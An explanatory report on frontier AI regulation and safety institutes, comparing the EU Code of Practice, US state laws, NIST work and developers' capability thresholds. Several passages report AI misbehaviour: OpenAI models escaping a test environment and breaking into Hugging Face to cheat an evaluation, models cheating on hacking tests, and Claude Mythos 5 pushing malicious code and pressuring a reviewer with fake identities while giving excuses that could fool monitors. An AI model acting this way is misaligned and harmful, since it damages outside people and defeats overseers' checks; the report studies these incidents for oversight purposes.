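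Work on standards for frontier models is at an early stage. One proposal, by Barrett and colleagues (2025), adapts the existing risk standards to general-purpose models, but it comes from independent researchers, not a standards body. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models can rely on the Code of Practice until a formal European standard exists.

### Can a certificate do more harm than good?

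One objection to certifying a company's process is that customers may assume a certified developer's models are safe, when the auditor has only confirmed that the company manages risk in an orderly way. The certificate could then make a dangerous product easier to sell. The company also pays the auditor and usually keeps the detailed findings private.

The best argument for governing the process is that other promises are hard to enforce without an audited one. For example, an outsider can learn whether OpenAI's staff keep to the 30-minute limit on top-priority alerts only if the company logs the alerts and lets somebody inspect the logs. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but to prove a breach, the attorney general would need to know what the tests found, who approved the release and when. A company with a working management system has those records,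 and it would have trouble explaining why they were missing.

Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal weight. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that NIST's draft cybersecurity profile could become a benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who accuse a company of carelessness. A developer that ignored the profile might then have to justify that choice in court.

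This reply is persuasive for precise promises but much weaker for vague ones. An auditor can check whether staff paused within half an hour, but could check little in xAI's list of procedures that it "may utilize". NIST also acknowledges that using its framework will not, by itself, give an organisation the right incentives.

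## Why regulators impose duties and leave the details to developers

Governments can supply the incentive that voluntary guidance lacks. They have mostly used that power to make developers write and follow a safety framework, leaving the thresholds to the companies. The EU's AI Act tells providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how, as the Center for AI Safety noted in *AI Safety Newsletter #59*. An early text of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) similarly required companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risks without prescribing "any particular standards" for their plans, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

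Regulators leave the details to developers partly because numbers in a law go out of date, as the EU's experience suggests. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or about ten trillion trillion calculations. This threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wrote it for 5 to 15 companies. By July 2025, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter*, they were warning of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

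California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition. A legal limit on how much a model may help someone make a pathogen would be far harder to write, because such help, unlike computing power, has no agreed unit. It would probably become outdated just as quickly.

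### How the EU Code works

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the Act's short duty into ten commitments. A company that signs must first write a framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish or file a changelog giving its reasons for any change.

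Next, the company identifies the risks of its model. Every signatory must consider four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes public mental health and the concentration of power. This combines the fixed list that developers prefer with the open-ended search that risk management standards recommend. It can also lead a company to assess risks that its own framework omits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has no category for manipulation.

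For each of the four risks, the company then defines its own *systemic risk tiers*. It must describe them in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The last requirement keeps a company from running out of thresholds when its models are most dangerous. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but the Code does not say how much risk is acceptable.

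The company must also leave a *safety margin*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it considers a rise of 25 percentage points in novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task unacceptable, and its tests show a rise of 20. The tests may have missed some of the model's ability, and users may later find ways around the filters. If the company adds 8 points to allow for this, the rise counts as 28 and the risk is unacceptable, but if it adds only 4, the rise counts as 24 and stays under the limit. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin and lists the uncertainties it should cover, so a company that chose 4 would have to defend that number but would not have broken a fixed rule.

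A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict or recall a model already on sale. This requirement resembles the general promise that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. Because Anthropic has signed the Code, a version of that promise still binds it in Europe, although it writes the criteria for acceptable risk itself.

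By the time a model goes on the market, the company must send the AI Office a *Model Report*. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it used and what would undermine its reasoning. It also gives the results of the evaluations, for which the Code has detailed rules, and describes the security around the model's weights. For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of what testers asked and how the model answered, so that the regulator can judge whether the test was any good, which it could not do from a score alone.

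The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A company can release its model on the day it sends the report. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models. The public sees a summary at most, because the Code requires publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

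The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period begins when the company learns of its model's involvement.

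Finally, the company must decide who is responsible for what. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management, and executives such as the head of research are responsible for the risks that their own work creates. Another executive, who must not also run research or products, monitors those risks. An internal auditor or someone similar checks that the system works. Companies evidently need help with this, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist.

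### Who signed and who refused

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign the code face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than those that prove compliance with the AI Act in some other way. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

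Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. The Code is much more detailed than the Act, but a company needs that detail to know whether it is complying, and Meta is still subject to the Act's duties. By not signing, Meta gave up a ready-made way to show compliance but gained more freedom to design its own, which could be reasonable for a company confident that its methods would satisfy the AI Office.

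### The first months of enforcement

The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards, fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these powers as a fallback if technical discussion with companies, the AI Office's "first tool of choice", falls short. The AI Office had already been holding such discussions for a year.

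The AI Office's capacity is limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and for higher pay to attract people who might otherwise join a company or the UK AI Security Institute. A small team can read a dozen companies' Model Reports but would struggle to repeat many of the companies' tests.

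The Commission sent its first information requests in August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and were the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Stan, OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation.

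Thirty companies is far more than the 5 to 15 the safety chapter was designed for, presumably because the Act's transparency duties apply to many more developers. The requests are a mild but necessary use of the new powers. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when its panel of scientific experts raises an alert. It can then ask for access to the source code.

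### The American state laws

California's SB 53 is shorter than the EU Code and covers a narrower set of harms. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

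- Gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- Evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" leave out harm that accumulates, such as a million small frauds. The definition also excludes information publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This sets a legal baseline for uplift close to Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI, so a developer in California can't excuse a dangerous answer by arguing that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same one.

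The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from models used only inside the company. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

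A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework," misses a required report, or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Amendments to address this copied much of California's wording, which leaves most of the specifics to developers. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New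 York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is still stricter than California's law in some respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules on reporting and publication.

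Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must report whether the developer has substantially complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then publishes a redacted copy. California legislators removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 to reduce opposition, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

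| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which the rules apply | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
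| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent compliance audit | Where appropriate | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident matters more than the shorter deadlines. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Under the EU Code, theft of the weights is a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt.

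The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of breach that a signatory must report to the AI Office within five days. Because it caused no death or injury, California would probably require a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator that hopes to learn from near misses would want to hear about it either way.

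### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026), makes the best case for California's approach. It describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the reasoning behind it. Public bodies then check what the companies say, and legislators can use the findings to write better rules.

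This is a persuasive argument for a first law. It treats SB 53 as a way to find out what a stricter law should contain, which is more realistic than expecting a legislature to choose a safe threshold for biological uplift in 2025. But it depends on the second half of the slogan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, so whistleblowing could be more useful than the objection implies, though it is an unreliable substitute for inspection.

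The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment, and it does not present SB 53 as the final law. Two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports. They have relevant expertise, but readers should consider these connections when weighing the report's confidence in letting companies design their own controls.

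### Counting one set of rules toward another

A developer that operates everywhere must satisfy all these regimes, some of which have provisions to limit duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document then meets California's reporting rules by following it, and breaks California law if it doesn't. New York has a similar provision. Illinois's provision is broader, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, because a federal standard must also match the state's requirements for risk assessments and audits.

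None of these provisions gives a developer credit in America for following the EU Code, but one document can meet many of the requirements of both the Code and SB 53. METR (2025) published an example framework that marks which passages come from each. The Code also says signatories may be able to rely on international standards where those cover its provisions, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate such standards.

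Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across the country. The Trump administration would prefer a lighter standard. Its executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini, the federal government had not challenged California's law or New York's. The firm thought Illinois's law was more vulnerable to a challenge because of its audits.

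Congress could settle the matter by overriding, or *preempting*, state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, leading developers would face audits twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

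A Senate draft reported in September goes further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking models would be a much bigger change than another reporting duty, because a federal official would have to decide how much risk is too much, which no state has taken on.

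Whether preemption would weaken safety depends on what replaces the state laws. Two federal audits a year would be stricter than anything California requires. A freeze on state laws combined with weak federal enforcement would leave the country with less protection than it has now and prevent experiments like Illinois's audit. SB 53 already stops applying wherever federal law preempts it.

### Higher standards or vaguer promises?

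An optimist can point first to the companies that had promised least. By METR's count, many signatories of the Seoul commitments still had no published policy in December 2025. SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to publish one. They also can't quietly abandon a commitment, because they must publish and justify any material change and risk a penalty if they mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks.

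The EU Code puts some pressure on what developers' frameworks contain. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, which they might otherwise leave to their discretion shortly before a release. This is valuable because a company with a finished model and waiting customers is badly placed to set its own limit. The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If the AI Office takes this requirement seriously, one developer's improvement should eventually become an obligation for the others.

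On a pessimistic view, a law of this kind punishes precision. One developer might promise not to release a model until outside experts have tried for 100 hours to break its filters and failed, while another promises safeguards "proportionate to the risk". If both release similar models after 60 hours of testing, the first has broken its framework and could owe California $1 million, while the second has probably done nothing wrong. A lawyer would tell the first company to word its framework like the second's, which an Illinois auditor would also find easier to pass.

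Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document, as OpenAI does with its *Preparedness Framework*, so the law enforces the less demanding document. They can do this in good faith, because a company may well be willing to attempt something difficult only if failure is not illegal.

The American penalties probably do little to change these calculations. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover. The EU's maximum is 3%, or $15 million for a company of that size and $600 million for one with revenue of $20 billion. Embarrassment, which Karnofsky thought would deter companies from breaking voluntary policies, may be a stronger deterrent in California than the fine.

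The laws seem likely to have both effects, but on different companies. They should improve the practices of developers that had weak frameworks or none, and they give the most careful developers a reason to be less specific. Which effect is larger depends on whether someone can reject a framework for being too vague or too lenient. The AI Office is better placed to do this than California's attorney general, because a signatory must define measurable tiers and justify them, and the Commission can demand further safeguards. The attorney general can act against a developer that breaks its framework or omits a required subject, but SB 53 provides no test for whether a threshold is too high.

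California could still require more precise frameworks. The Carnegie report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state must make early in implementing the law. If California accepts general statements now, developers will have little reason to write firmer ones when they revise their policies.

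## Why safety institutes measure and rarely prescribe

A regulator would need to know how dangerous a model at a developer's threshold is before rejecting that threshold as too high, but the tests that could measure this are still immature. Safety institutes work mainly on improving these tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks" of advanced AI, according to a description quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

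The institutes' case for measuring first is partly statistical. Suppose, hypothetically, that a law banned any model able to answer more than 65% of certain dangerous chemistry questions, and that a model got 60% right on a 200-question test. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%, and the tester couldn't tell whether the model was legal. With 2,000 questions the margin would shrink to about 2 points, but the tester still wouldn't know how well the questions predict someone's ability to make a weapon.

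Models can also cheat on tests, which can make a score overstate their skill. In one analysis of hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, so a tester can't apply a standard correction. Tests for misalignment are harder still. UK AISI calls them "nascent" because the tester has to find out whether a model would misbehave given the chance, as well as whether it could.

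The other argument for measuring without prescribing is that it helps institutes get access to models. The technology news site CTech notes that UK AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with developers. A company risks less by handing over an unfiltered model if the tester has no power to block its release. If the tester were a regulator, the company's lawyers might advise it to provide only what the law requires. This seems plausible but is hard to check, since the EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

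These arguments are persuasive against a precise numerical limit but weaker against a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI applied such a rule to itself when it treated Astra as over the Critical threshold because it could not show that the model was below it. Governments could require the same of every developer without waiting for perfect tests, but some harmless models would then face restrictions.

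### What the British institute publishes

Much of UK AISI's published work is about methods. The institute gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, so that other testers can repeat its work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tests whether a model would sabotage safety research.

The institute came closer to prescribing in its early 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. A developer following them first states what its safeguards must achieve, then describes the safeguards and collects evidence that they work. It also plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The result is a short safety case, which would show if a developer had never decided what its filters were for. But the developer still chooses the requirement, as it does under NIST's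 framework.

UK AISI also publishes trends across many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. A minister can use such a trend to judge how quickly a policy will go out of date, even if nobody agrees on the score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

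### NIST's unfinished series

The American institute contributes to a series of NIST technical documents, most of which are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse powerful models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests of language models | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
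| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for benchmark results | Published report, 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Initial public draft, 24 November 2026; comments until 22 February 2027 |

AI 800-1, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), gives the most guidance on what a developer should do. It covers every stage from anticipating misuse to responding to it after release, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* presents the advice as voluntary. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the document but asked for five changes, the first about risk thresholds. The Trump administration took office days after the draft appeared, and NIST's newer documents in the series have been about measurement.

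NIST's draft of AI 800-2 gives practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". AI 800-3 deals with the uncertainty in the scores. A model's score depends partly on its ability and partly on how hard the chosen questions are, and the report's statistical method separates the two. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A regulator would need this work before fining anyone over a test score.

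NIST (2026) has also drafted a more general evaluation method, AI 200-2, designed to be customisable for many kinds of AI system. Like the AI Risk Management Framework, it has to suit users with very different risks.

The American institute also tests models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test the institute developed with Scale AI. It has 600 questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to answer as the benefits rose or the risks fell.

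The benchmark has no pass mark. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. By September it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers and testers elsewhere can't adopt a method they haven't seen, though there may be good security reasons for hiding individual test questions.

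### From safety to security

Both institutes lost the word "Safety" from their names in 2025. In February, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still does a good deal of work on misaligned models, so its job is broader than the new name suggests.

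The American change in June 2025 altered the mandate more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as a cover for regulation and censorship. Its tasks now included comparing American models with those of foreign adversaries and opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology. That September it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them behind American ones in performance and security. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

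These mandates affect what institutes measure. CAISSI's government sponsors chose chemistry for the Scale benchmark because chemistry is important to national security. An institute with a mandate to defend American industry also has a reason to test Chinese models and publish unflattering results. Those results may well be correct, but they would be more credible if another institute reproduced them.

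Institutes in Asia have kept a wider view of safety. Singapore's, based at Nanyang Technological University, has led research on whether safeguards work in different languages. Japan's has published a guide to evaluation, which covers fairness and privacy, and a guide to *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. South Korea's is part of a government-funded electronics research body and has a legal basis in the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026.

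The EU is the exception, because the AI Office represents it in the institutes' international network and also enforces the AI Act. The office can therefore help develop a test and later use the result against a company. This should make its tests more relevant to the law, though developers may be more guarded with it than with other institutes.

### China's two frameworks

China has both a broad national framework and a more specific one from a research laboratory. A national standards committee on cybersecurity published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. It covers risks from the technology itself, from its uses and from its wider effects on society, including loss of human control and help with weapons. It suggests grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. Like NIST, the committee sets no test score at which a developer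 must stop.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that also trains models, produced guidance closer to a Western company's safety framework. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written with the consultancy Concordia AI and published in July 2025, sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. It calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment when a yellow line is crossed, and for suspending development or deployment at a red line.

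The laboratory applied the framework to leading models that month and found none over a red line. It placed most of them over the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. These results are now far out of date. The approach resembles Google DeepMind's, which sets an early-warning level below a critical one. The laboratory also assesses models it did not build, so it partly plays the role of a safety institute.

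### One model in three laboratories

Institutes need to get similar results from the same model if later limits are to depend on their measurements. The international network tried this in its first joint test, in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text.

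The institutes found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making a model cheaper to run. For example, one laboratory might store the weights with less numerical precision than another to save memory, or word its instructions slightly differently. Both would report a score for "Llama 3.1 405B", but they would have tested somewhat different things.

The academic questions were fairly easy to test, and none required judging how far a model had helped someone make a pathogen. If laboratories can differ on such questions, a developer could easily pass in one country and fail in another when the threshold is based on a dangerous capability. In later joint work in ten languages, human and AI graders also sometimes disagreed on whether an answer was safe.

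The network, now called the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has since agreed on some common practices for running tests. But its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) covers only fairly simple tests. It excludes attempts to break safeguards and the special problems of testing *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so it would not help a regulator decide whether a score of 60% is too high.

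### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI best demonstrated what a government tester can add through a test that went wrong. In July 2026 it challenged seven models to hack into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. It left the models connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters, which was common practice when measuring a model's full ability.

In 10 of the 122 runs, models acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

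Nine of the 10 runs came from the 43 that used Mythos 5, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. One came from the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none from the 44 runs of the other five models. A developer can't easily make this comparison, because its rivals are unlikely to give it access to their models with the filters off. The figures are only a rough guide because the institute had set up some tasks incorrectly, which made them look to the model as if they couldn't be solved within the rules.

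UK AISI then investigated why the model had done it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the reviewer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it usually said when asked separately that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

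Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A developer that relies on asking a model what is acceptable could therefore get a reassuring answer and still release a model that behaves badly during a long task. The researchers could study this closely because they had the full written reasoning of every model they analysed, including those from competing companies.

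Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. A developer's monitor that accepts such explanations may let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason.

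Anthropic investigated in parallel, and the two groups shared their findings but published separately. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Possible explanations are better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may partly explain Claude Opus 5.5's good results. If Anthropic had been the only investigator, the public would have had only the interpretation of the company that sells the model.

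Outside scrutiny can also improve a developer's own search for problems. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models got into real systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic realised the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident from January.

But the institute made serious mistakes too. UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring happened to flag unusual traffic. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block a model during a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the incident showed a need for broader discussion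 of how to evaluate capable agents safely. Any law that required more testing of this kind would also need to ensure that the testers are secure.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation. They do not set a rate of unauthorised attacks above which a developer should withhold a model.

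### What if a developer says no?

The institutes' most obvious weakness is that they rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. In early September, only a month after the incident report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

American policy seems at least as likely an explanation as resentment over that report. Anthropic initially offered the model only to organisations in the United States and said it was working with the government to widen access. Over the summer, the Trump administration had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation of the model. If American policy was the reason, a British institute could lose access to a model even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

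The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Some evidence supports this. OpenAI gave the institute access to Astra around the same time, and by late October Järviniemi and colleagues had published results from testing Mythos 5.1 with full access to its reasoning. So Anthropic's cooperation had resumed within weeks, but the institute can't use a test after release to persuade a company to delay the release or add safeguards beforehand.

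The stronger reply is that voluntary access has been unusually deep. UK AISI received unfiltered models and their private reasoning. It also published embarrassing findings about two leading developers and kept working with both. A reluctant company complying with a legal order might give much less. Still, the companies least willing to cooperate may most need testing, and the institute can do little to test them unless they publish their weights.

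A government could address this by requiring developers to submit their most capable models to the institute before release, without giving the institute a veto. The institute would still only test models, but developers could no longer opt out. It would be difficult to specify the required access in enough detail that a company could not satisfy the law with a filtered model and a few days' notice.

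## Capability thresholds compared

A safety institute can measure what a model does, but deciding whether the model is too dangerous requires a limit, which developers set in their capability thresholds. The table below compares the wording of those thresholds for five risks and includes the two most relevant legal texts.

| Risk | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | EU Code | SB 53 |
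|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; or replaces scarce experts in developing novel ones | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat High and Critical | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale"; a lower tracked level covers "significant" harm | Company writes its own tiers | No threshold; covers expert-level help |
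| Cyberattack | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this to many hardened critical systems, or invents and executes new kinds of attack | Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Company writes its own tiers | No threshold; covers attacks without meaningful human oversight |
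| Automation of AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost; or the pace of progress doubles | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | No separate tiers; counts under loss of control | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates"; or the model automates any research team at similar cost | No separate tiers required | None |
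| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None yet | Exploratory: substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Company writes its own tiers | None |
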